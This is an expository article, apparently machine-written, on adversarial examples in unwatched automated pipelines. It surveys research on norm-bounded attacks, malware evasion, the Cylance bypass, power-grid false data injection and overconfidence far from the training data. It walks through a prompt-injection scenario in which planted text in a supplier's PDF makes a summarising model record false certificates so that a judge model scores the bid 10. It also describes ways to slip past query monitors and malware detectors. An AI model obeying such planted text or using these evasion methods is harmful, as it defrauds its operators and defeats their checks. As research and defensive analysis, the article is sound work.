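# Adversarial examples without size limits in automated AI pipelines

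## Why would an attacker keep changes small, and when is there no need?

An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, a recording, a program or a page of text, that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Most research on the subject concerns inputs that differ so slightly from ordinary ones that a person comparing the two would see no difference. That restriction makes sense where people look at the inputs, but in many systems nobody does. Companies connect models into automated pipelines, where one system's output becomes the next system's input and no person checks in between. An attacker who can feed data into such a pipeline may change an input by any amount or write one from scratch.

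Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories) labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign each one to a category they chose. They succeeded on every sample they tried. In one randomly chosen set, the classifier labelled every altered picture an ostrich, after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

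Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write that paper, later argued in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) for a wider definition, which requires only that the attacker intend to cause a mistake, not that the change be small. One of his examples is an unaltered phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model of the time tagged only as "material". The photo qualifies because the photographer had looked for a setting strange enough to fool the model. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also rejects imperceptibility as part of the definition, because if a change had to be imperceptible to people, no adversarial example could ever fool a person.

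### The norm-bounded problem

Even so, most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and asks how much damage it can do. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel in each colour), y is its correct label, and θ is the model's learned weights. The attacker adds δ, a list with one change for each number in x. The loss L rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label, so a high enough loss means a wrong answer. The condition at the end, called the norm bound, caps ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single number, at ε. A common cap for small photographs is 8/255. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so this cap lets each value move by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range.

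An attacker who knows the weights can find a good δ with little computation. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel by the full ε in its harmful direction, in one step. Tiny changes are enough because they add up. If a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and sums the results, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, and n can exceed 100,000 for a photograph.

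Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*) used a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps and corrects the change after each one to stay within the cap. They also defined the defender's goal, which is to choose θ so that the average loss stays low even when the attacker picks the worst allowed δ for every input. Training a model on these worst cases is called adversarial training.

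Defended models still make mistakes under attack, even when the attacker must keep changes small. Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 defended models published up to 2024 in *VanillaBench*. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% when attacked with changes limited to 8/255. The best undefended model labels 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly.

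### What the bound stood in for

The literature gives two main reasons for limiting the size of changes, and papers often mix them. The first is that a person may see the altered input. Mądry and colleagues chose the set of allowed changes to capture whether two pictures look alike to a person. That choice assumes an attack in which somebody would notice a clumsy alteration and intervene.

Besides stealth, the other reason to keep changes small is to preserve the correct label. A researcher needs the right answers to count a model's errors, and nobody has labelled the altered pictures. If the change is small enough, the original's label still applies. Goodfellow prefers this explanation, which implies that ε, the limit on the size of the change, should be as large as possible while the class stays the same. It also implies that researchers would test on every possible input if they could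 label it. Goodfellow calls the norm-bounded problem a toy game that is good for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical security.

The cap also doesn't reliably preserve an image's correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and models that were too insensitive to change still labelled it a 3. They also attacked a model with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. When they altered images by hand within that cap, the model agreed with human labellers 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the alterations had changed which digits the images showed.

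Tramèr and colleagues also give the broad definition in symbols, with no distance in it. Let O be an oracle that returns the true label of any input, or "garbage" where no label makes sense, and let f be the model. An adversarial example is any input x* that an attacker creates such that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). Researchers fell back on distances because somebody has to supply O. Taken literally, the definition also means that a classifier with ten categories and no way to decline is wrong about every picture of television static, because O would return "garbage".

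This is roughly why many researchers leave the unrestricted attacker out. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) treats fooling a model with arbitrary pixels as trivial and outside the purpose of defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise concedes that a wrong answer may sound trivial when the new input does not resemble the old one. That seems a fair judgement of what is scientifically puzzling, but it gets security backwards, because an easy attack is worse for the defender than a hard one. A review, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), asks why an attacker should have to avoid big changes if machines, unlike people, cannot spot them and act on them.

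### Five rules for the attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at real systems to work out what attackers have to preserve. They distinguished five rules.

Under the tightest rule, *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker starts from an ordinary input that someone else chose and can only change it in ways a person can't detect. The norm bound is meant to approximate this rule but does so poorly. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

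In *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker also starts with a given input but can make any change that leaves the content intact. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture, put a wide border around it or film the match off a television screen. Viewers can see the changes but don't mind, because they want to watch the fight.

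With a *non-suspicious input*, the attacker has no starting point and may produce anything that a person would take for real. The scenario is a voicemail or television advertisement that makes a voice assistant unlock a security system or buy something while the people in the room hear nothing odd. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario requires someone suspicious to be listening and a device that does not confirm the command aloud.

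A *content-constrained input* can look like anything as long as it carries its payload. Spam, for example, has to get past the filter and still deliver its advertisement. An attacker can likewise rewrite malware freely, provided the program still runs and does its damage, and human perception may not matter in that case.

The last case is the *unconstrained input*. A thief who has stolen a phone that unlocks by face recognition can hold anything up to the camera. The thief has to physically build the object, but it doesn't need to look like a face to a person.

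The first rule, which requires an indistinguishable change, is the closest to what most published defences assume. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker needed to follow it and found no compelling case. A less noticeable attack often helps, because it may work for longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one.

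Their best-known illustration is the stop sign, a standard example in papers on self-driving cars. Subtly altering a sign takes expertise and may not work on the model in the actual car. It is easier to knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and makes the car's detector miss it in any light and from any angle. Wind sometimes knocks signs over too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. More sensitive image recognition does not help against this attack.

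Crude attacks on the model itself can take just as little effort. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and showed the results to the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best defended model for that task. They used no knowledge of its weights or training data, and the median number of tries before it made an error was six. An attacker doesn't even need to alter the input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow adds that a real attacker can then send that input repeatedly.

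*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) replies directly to the claim that no real case needs an invisible change. It gives a good counterexample, ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network wants a particular advertisement to get through, so it cannot keep drawing new ones until one does, but it can download the blocker and inspect the model inside. The change has to be small because the person reading the web page sees the same pixels as the model and should notice nothing. The paper's altered images succeeded every time against seven visual detectors.

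An attacker doesn't need to keep changes small when nobody is there to notice them. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera used to detect people banned from a site. If guards patrol the entrance, an intruder needs a disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face. If no guards are watching, the researchers classify the attack as unconstrained, even though the camera and software are the same.

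Evidence from actual attacks is limited, but it also suggests that attackers don't usually rely on imperceptible changes. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's deep-learning detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the detector's training data, which would be unlikely if attackers were making imperceptible changes to familiar pages. However, the database would not include attacks that nobody noticed, and the team concluded that it could not yet prove the claim in the paper's title.

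### The threat model of an unwatched pipeline

In an unwatched pipeline, the attacker controls some upstream data, meaning data that enters the chain before the model under attack. Examples are a web page that a search tool will fetch, an invoice in a company's inbox, the scene in front of a vehicle's camera or a message from another model. The attacker does not control the model or its operator's instructions. The model turns the data into a label, a score or text, and another program acts on that output by ranking a result, releasing a payment, applying the brakes or composing the next model's input. Nobody looks at the data before the program acts, though people may read the logs later.

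In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and observe the answers. Real attackers may have even less access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 practitioners, found that models in industry are part of larger pipelines and that research often assumes attackers have information that is seldom available in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes the extreme case of network intrusion detection software that outsiders can neither inspect nor query, where the practical attacks are simple changes made blindly.

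Denying attackers direct access to a model protects it less than one might expect. Apruzzese and colleagues report that in a 2021 contest to slip phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A pipeline also carries an outsider's data to places that the outsider cannot reach directly. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most businesses have no immediate need for attack-resistant models, partly because a model for internal use that never deals with customers is an unlikely target. That reasoning holds if the model's data is internal as well as its users, but a model three steps down a chain may have no outside users and still routinely process text from outsiders.

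An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer. Attacks on pipelines tend to be targeted because the attacker wants the next program to do something useful to them, and random nonsense from the model may just cause a crash. This somewhat weakens the complaint that such attacks are trivial, since making a model approve a specific payment is harder than making it misclassify static.

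In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that a language model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives its operator's instructions and the outside data as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. A judge model is a language model that grades the output of other models, for instance from 1 to 10. A reward model also produces scores, but its scores are used to train another model, which learns to produce whatever scores well.

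### One hostile document

Suppose a company takes bids from suppliers as PDF files. In stage one, a program extracts the text from each file. In stage two, a language model condenses the text into one page with fixed headings for price, delivery date, certificates and remarks. In stage three, a judge model reads that page and scores the bid from 1 to 10. In stage four, a purchasing program orders from the highest scorer if that score is at least 8.

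A dishonest supplier submits a bid at twice the going price. The first page looks normal. The next thirty pages repeat, in large type, an instruction for any AI system to record that this supplier holds every required certificate and to copy the line below into the remarks. That line is a jumble of characters that the supplier found, by trial and error on a publicly available model, to raise scores.

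The extractor checks only that the file opens, so all thirty-one pages go through. The summarising model follows the planted instruction (a prompt injection) and fills in the certificates and remarks accordingly. The judge model receives a tidy page with a false list and one odd line, and returns a 10. The purchasing program receives only the supplier's name and a score above 8, so it places the order. A buyer would have rejected the file within seconds of opening it, but the process doesn't include a human check.

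The bid in this attack doesn't have to resemble an honest one. The norm-bounded problem can't describe the attack, because the supplier wrote the document and there is no original x to measure a distance from. But the file still has to open, the odd line has to make it into the summary, and the inflated price has to stay in the bid, because the supplier's goal is to collect it. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of document a content-constrained input, whereas an attacker who only wanted to jam the process could send anything.

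All of this happens after the company's models have finished training. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning. Goodfellow distinguishes it from adversarial examples, which by definition are inputs to a model already in use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a well-known case of poisoning. It learned from its conversations, and Raff and colleagues recount that Twitter users taught it to produce racist tweets. Reward models are a borderline case. A text that gets an undeserved score from a reward model is an adversarial example when it is scored, even though the false score is then used to train another model.

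## What still limits an attacker who may change an input by any amount?

An attacker who may change an input by any amount still has to benefit from the attack, which rules out many inputs that would fool the model. The dishonest supplier's bid, for instance, had to keep its inflated price. Where a program compares several sensor readings, a false reading has to agree with the others. The attacker also has to find an input that works, which takes knowledge of the model, repeated attempts or money. These limits apply whether or not a person looks at the input.

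### The payload constraint

The payload constraint requires an input to still do its job after the attacker has altered it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) gives a formal version, mainly for malware. The paper's *problem space* contains real objects, such as programs and PDF files, and its *feature space* contains the lists of numbers that represent those objects to a model. If z is a program and φ converts programs into these lists, the model receives only φ(z).

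An attacker who knows the model can calculate which numbers would fool it. But there is usually no way to run φ backwards and obtain a working program that has those numbers. The attacker has to search through changes to the program itself:

minimise f(φ(T(z))) over all T that satisfy four constraints

T is a sequence of changes to the program. The value of f is the model's highest score for any class other than the attacker's target class, minus its score for the target class. The attack works if f is negative. Unlike the norm-bounded problem, this one has no ε.

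First, the attacker can only use *available transformations*. Even an unbounded attack on a picture can't push a pixel beyond the darkest or brightest value that the file format allows. In software, adding code is often safe and removing it is risky. The attack must also *preserve semantics*, so altered malware must still do its damage. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues instead require both versions to pass a set of tests.

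*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the attack still works after any processing the input goes through before it reaches the model, such as image compression, noise filtering or the removal of code that never runs. Finally, *plausibility* means that a person who inspected the object would think it was real. Plausibility is unnecessary when nobody watches the pipeline, but the other three constraints still apply.

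These constraints make attacks on programs less predictable than attacks on pictures. An attacker can change each pixel independently, but adding a single function call to an app may require valid parameters and several imported components, which alter other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features*. They can raise or lower the model's score, and the attacker generally can't calculate the effect in advance. The researchers prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack in the feature space exists, and that the attacker is sure to succeed if, in addition, every permitted set of feature values can be produced by some valid change to the object. Pictures come close to meeting this second condition, unlike programs.

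The constraints did little to protect DREBIN, the Android malware detector that the team attacked. DREBIN records which features an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses, and adds up a weight for each one. The team also attacked a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to alter more features. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. The simulated attacker knew everything about both models.

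The attack software took working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones. It placed each piece behind a condition that is always false, so the new code never runs and the malware behaves as before. It also disguised the condition so that tools for removing unused code would have trouble detecting it.

Every malicious app that the software could rebuild fooled both the ordinary and the hardened detector. This count excludes apps on which the transplant tool crashed; the team attributes the crashes to bugs in a research prototype. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The hardened detector forced the attacker to add more features, but the finished apps had much the same overall statistics. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring an attacker's effort by distance in the feature space overestimates how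 well the defence works.

A defender can try to use the payload constraint against attackers. If attackers can only add to a program, a model in which additions never lower the suspicion score should be hard to fool. Pierazzi and colleagues report that such models exist for Windows malware, but that they raise many false alarms and detect 13% less on average. An attacker could also transplant a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app, rather than adding harmless code to malware, although the team did not test this.

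### Text from a video game

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers, who said they were not AI experts, used a much simpler version of the same idea to defeat Cylance's commercial antivirus product. The product gave each file a score from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). The researchers switched on detailed logging, which showed them the scores, and then took the software apart on their own computers.

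The researchers found that the model used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on text inside the file. They also found a short list of program families, including the online game *Rocket League*, for which a separate mechanism could override the model's verdict. They guessed that Cylance had retrained the model to stop it from flagging the game, and that this had left a bias towards the game's text. They bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from its main program and appended it to a known hacking tool. The tool's score went from −852 to 999.

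The researchers cut the addition to 60 kilobytes by comparing the game's text with the entries in the model. They tested it on 384 malicious files, and the detector marked 88.54% of them as harmless when they appended the text several times. The payload constraint barely limited the attack, because text at the end of a file doesn't change the program's instructions. The researchers also ran modified files on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing blocked them.

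Other sources give lower success rates. SecurityWeek reported over 83% for the same 384 files. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives about 85% for the researchers' tests and 50% for Cylance's own. Even 50% is bad for the defender, because an attacker whose first file fails can modify another.

Cylance issued a patch three days after it learned of the problem. The patch added anti-tampering controls to the part of the software that reads files, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not check this. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop these particular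 strings from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features.

An automated check could probably have caught the appended text, because a preprocessing step can strip out text that a program never uses before the model scores the file. Pierazzi and colleagues' transplanted code would be harder to remove, because they designed it to survive such a step. Automated checks therefore limit an attacker only if the attacker can't easily produce an input that passes them. For instance, a simple range check rejects any number outside a fixed interval, including in the internal states that some models pass to each other, but it doesn't stop a harmful value inside that interval.

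### Readings that have to agree

Some programs compare an input with other data before they act on it. The attacker then has to make all the data agree, which can be impossible or very easy, depending on how much of it the attacker controls. Power grids are a good example because the check is a short piece of algebra.

A control centre can't directly measure everything it needs to know about a grid. Software estimates the unknown quantities from meter readings, and there are usually more readings than unknowns, so that errors show up as disagreements. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the standard simplified model:

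z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknowns, z is the list of m readings and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers that converts any state of the grid into the readings it should produce. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine H. The software chooses the estimate x̂ whose predicted readings, Hx̂, are closest to the actual ones, giving more weight to more accurate meters. Then it computes the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, which is the distance between the actual and predicted readings. If the residual is larger than a threshold τ, the software concludes that some readings are bad.

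Now suppose that an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. The attacker picks any error c to plant in the estimate and sets a = Hc. These are exactly the changes that the meters would have shown if the state of the grid had really shifted by c. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the difference between actual and predicted readings becomes:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual doesn't change. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones also pass, however large c is.

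In a small example, three equally accurate meters measure one unknown, x. The first two read x and the third reads 2x, so H = (1, 1, 2). If the readings are (10, 10, 20), the estimate is (10 + 10 + 2 × 20) / 6 = 10. The readings agree, so the residual is 0. The table shows what happens when an attacker alters one, two or all three readings.

| Amounts added | Readings received | Estimate of x | Residual |
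|---|---|---|---|
| none | (10, 10, 20) | 10 | 0 |
| (50, 0, 0) | (60, 10, 20) | 18.3 | 45.6 |
| (50, 50, 0) | (60, 60, 20) | 26.7 | 57.7 |
| (50, 50, 100) | (60, 60, 120) | 60 | 0 |

The check tests whether the readings are consistent, regardless of their size. The largest change, which alters all three meters, does the most damage and is the only one the check doesn't detect. A smaller change that leaves out the third meter produces the largest residual, because two false readings then conflict with a true one.

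Suppose the alarm goes off at a residual of 5. An attacker who controls only the first meter can add about 5.5 to its reading without setting off the alarm, which moves the estimate by about 0.9. An attacker who controls all three meters can move the estimate by 50 or by 50,000, although a separate range check might reject the larger change. Lowering the threshold would further restrict the first attacker but not the second. A single meter that nobody can tamper with would stop the second attacker, because in this example every nonzero c changes all three readings.

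Larger grids are more exposed than the example suggests, because most meters depend on only a few of the unknowns. The longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), proves that an undetectable attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters, but far fewer can be enough. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker planting a chosen error in one chosen quantity needed to control only 10 meters in most cases. If any error would do, an ordinary PC found an attack using at most four meters in about 0.11 seconds.

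Getting access is the difficult part. The attacker has to know H, which changes whenever equipment goes out of service and which normally only the control centre has. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The algebra also relies on a simplified model of power flow that becomes less accurate for large grids. The 2011 version adds that staff usually take part in decisions and experienced operators may spot something odd, a safeguard missing from a pipeline with no people in it.

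The same reasoning applies to documents. A purchasing program might compare an invoice with the order confirmation and the delivery note before it pays. If the supplier wrote all three, they will match whatever price the supplier chooses. The comparison becomes useful when one of them comes from the buyer's own warehouse.

In network intrusion detection, features have to agree with each other in large part because of how networks work. For example, the number of bytes in a connection has to fit the number of packets. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* gives these correlations as one reason why attacks that adjust each feature separately are impractical against real detectors.

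### Knowledge, queries and money

Some researchers think papers already assume too powerful an attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, by Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) of IBM Research and Stony Brook University, argues that papers routinely assume unlimited access to the model and ignore everything around it. A defence then has to be nearly perfect and built into the model itself, because reviewers assume a clever attacker will get around anything else. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also doubted that the usual measure of robustness, the share of altered test inputs that a model still labels correctly, carries over to deployed systems.

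One of the papers Eykholt and colleagues criticize is a 2023 paper on hospital records. In its attack, a nurse or doctor looks up a patient's file without permission and hides this by making other requests that confuse the hospital's anomaly detector. The paper assumes that the attacker has the detector's weights and knows all or part of the access log. The success rate for the covering requests fell from 100% with the full log to 25% with only part of it. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would know even that much. They calculate that 30% of a week's log is 24,749 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. They argue that anyone with enough technical access to get the rest could simply bypass the detector.

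They also tested whether a defender could notice an attack while the attacker was still preparing it. They trained an image classifier with adversarial training, then ran 100 white-box and 100 black-box attacks on it, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Every attack eventually succeeded, after an average of about 21 queries for white-box attacks and 72 for black-box attacks. They then added a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if it is nearly identical to any of them. Only 7 of the white-box attacks and 13 of the black-box attacks then succeeded before the alarm.

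Attackers can adapt by sending harmless pictures between their attempts. With 35 rounds of harmless queries, the successes rose to 25 and 23, and Eykholt and colleagues report that with more rounds the attack almost always worked. They argue that the extra queries take time and money, and that the attacker has to guess how far back the monitor checks. In tests on more than 130,000 ordinary photographs and voice commands, the monitor raised no false alarms.

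That last result is less reassuring when the attacker has no norm bound. The monitor detects norm-bounded attacks because they send a long series of almost identical pictures. Ordinary users cause no alarms because their inputs are unrelated. But an attacker who can submit anything may try a completely different input each time, and those inputs would also look unrelated. The experiment shows that one common style of attack is easy to notice, but it didn't test an attacker without a norm bound.

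The argument is stronger where the model gives outsiders no answer at all, as with network intrusion detectors. A hospital doesn't show staff the scores from its anomaly detector either. An intruder may have to infer the result from indirect signs, such as malware that stops reporting back. Failed attempts can also harm the attacker, because a rejected input may get an account blocked or prompt a human investigation. Eykholt and colleagues note that even attacks designed to avoid rejection still needed a few hundred rejected queries.

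Attackers' knowledge also goes out of date. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for treating models as fixed, although many deployed models keep changing. In the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, the stock of harmless code stays useful only while the detector's weights remain roughly the same.

In other cases, though, generous assumptions about access turned out to be realistic. Cylance shipped its whole model to customers, so the researchers could run as many files through it as they liked without Cylance seeing a single query. No monitor on the company's side would have helped. Eykholt and colleagues themselves describe four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and outsiders had ample access in all of them:

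- The face-recognition company Clearview AI left source code and passwords on a misconfigured server, from which an attacker could have taken the model.
- The email-security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, trained a copy of the model on the results and used the copy to design emails that got through.
- Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky used a similar method against their own firm's cloud-based malware detector.
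- Two fraudsters in China fed deepfake images straight into a face-recognition app through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices.

The last case, the only one involving criminals, shows how an automated check can do part of a human observer's job. The app tested whether the face belonged to a live person, so the fraudsters had to produce lifelike images even though nobody was watching.

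Eykholt and colleagues instead conclude from these cases that the defenders made access too easy and that ordinary security measures would have helped. This is sound advice, but unlimited access is still a realistic assumption for products that customers install or that accept queries from anyone. An attacker can also practise on a copy, as with Proofpoint, and then needs very few queries to the real system.

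Knowing a model's weights saves an attacker effort, but an attack can often work without that knowledge. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to decide which parts of a file to change and then tried different values. Trying more candidates at each step helped, but with diminishing returns, because the gradients had already identified the important places. The paper suggests that an attacker without gradients could make random changes instead and keep whichever works best. This would take more computing time or more queries.

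Phishing pages are the best evidence of how real criminals work within these limits. Eykholt and colleagues report that few of the pages Apruzzese and colleagues examined showed signs of deliberate evasion. Those that did used blurring, cropping and misspelling, and none used a published attack algorithm. A phishing page still has to convince a human victim, so it can't be arbitrary. But the victim doesn't see the genuine page beside it, and may not mind a blurred logo.

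This evidence supports the complaint about access, since the phishers apparently didn't need gradients or the model's weights. It doesn't show that models are therefore safer than the research suggests. Papers that assume attackers know too much usually also assume they may not make visible changes, but the phishers made such changes with very little effort.

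## Why do models answer confidently on inputs unlike their training data?

An attacker who may change an input by any amount will often end up with one unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer, often stays high on such inputs, so the next program in the pipeline can't rely on low confidence as a signal not to act. Confidence can even rise as the input moves further from the training data, and for one common family of networks this rise is mathematically guaranteed.

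### From scores to confidence

A classifier with K classes first computes a score for each class, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and a score can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

confidence in class k = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so they are divided among the classes it has, even when the input is television static. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the class scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training widens the gap in favour of the correct class on the training examples, but doesn't directly control the gap on other inputs.

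In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) worked out what happens on inputs unlike the training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers consist of layers of these units, with only weighted sums and simple pooling steps in between.

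Each unit is on or off, depending on the sign of the number it receives. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its scores are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. V has one row of weights per class, and a holds one constant per class. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

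Multiplying almost any input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray from the origin. The ray eventually stays in one region, because there are only finitely many regions and each is convex, so the ray can't return to one it has left. In that final region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. As α grows, the score of the class with the largest v_k · x exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the model's confidence in that class tends to 1.

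Consider a network that takes one positive input x and gives two classes the scores 2x and x. The scores differ by x, so the network's confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.731 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 10. If every training example lay between 0 and 1, the network would be far more confident at 10 than on any input it was trained on.

The theorem has mild conditions. It covers networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers that use ReLU or leaky ReLU. No two classes may have identical rows of weights within a region, because the scores of two such classes would rise at the same rate in every direction. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest-growing score.

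Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't help here because a larger α cancels out the division. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because these answers have high confidence.

### Pixels have limits

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an attacker can't multiply a picture by an arbitrarily large number. Hein and colleagues tested how much protection this limit gives. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about it, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced the out-of-range values with the nearest permitted ones. The ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting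 images.

Other data, such as an amount of money or a count of bytes, may have no natural maximum, so a range check has to supply the limit.

High confidence far from the data isn't inevitable for every kind of classifier. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each score from the input's distance to stored training examples:

f_k(x) = Σ w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), summed over the training examples x_l

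Far from every training example, all the exponentials shrink towards zero. The scores do too, so the confidence spreads evenly over the classes. Hein and colleagues also prove how far away the input must be for this to happen. Suppose there are ten classes, γ is 1, and the weights for any two classes differ by at most 10 in total. Every class then gets between 9% and 11% confidence once the input is at least 2.2 units from the nearest training example. They call getting a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem.

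### Training on noise

The paper's remedy is to change the training. Half of the pictures in each training batch are noise, and training penalizes the network for confidence in any class on these pictures. A stronger version, called ACET, first alters each noise picture by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the network's confidence, then applies the penalty to the result. The table shows the average confidence in the top class for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

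| Input | Ordinary training | Plain noise added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a set with other categories | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Test photographs altered to cause errors | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

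ACET lowered confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, without losing accuracy. Its error rate on ordinary photographs was 8.44%, against 8.87% for ordinary training. For scaled-up noise whose values had been returned to the valid range, the share of pictures that got over 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On photographs of unfamiliar things, average confidence fell to 26.3% for house numbers but stayed at 76.4% for CIFAR-100. An attacker with no norm bound can choose a kind of picture on which confidence stays high, instead of one that resembles noise.

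### Fooling images

Researchers found that models confidently label meaningless pictures before a theorem explained why. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made pictures that people can't recognise but that leading classifiers of the time labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. They mainly tested AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories.

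An evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but not its gradients, produced the pictures. It kept the highest-scoring picture so far for each category. It repeatedly chose one of these pictures, altered it at random and ran it through the network. If the altered picture scored higher than the current best in any category, it replaced that picture.

The team tried two ways of encoding a picture. In the *direct encoding*, the software changed pixels independently, and the results looked like static. In the *indirect encoding*, a small network took each pixel's position and returned its colour. One random change to that network alters the whole picture, and the results tend to have stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

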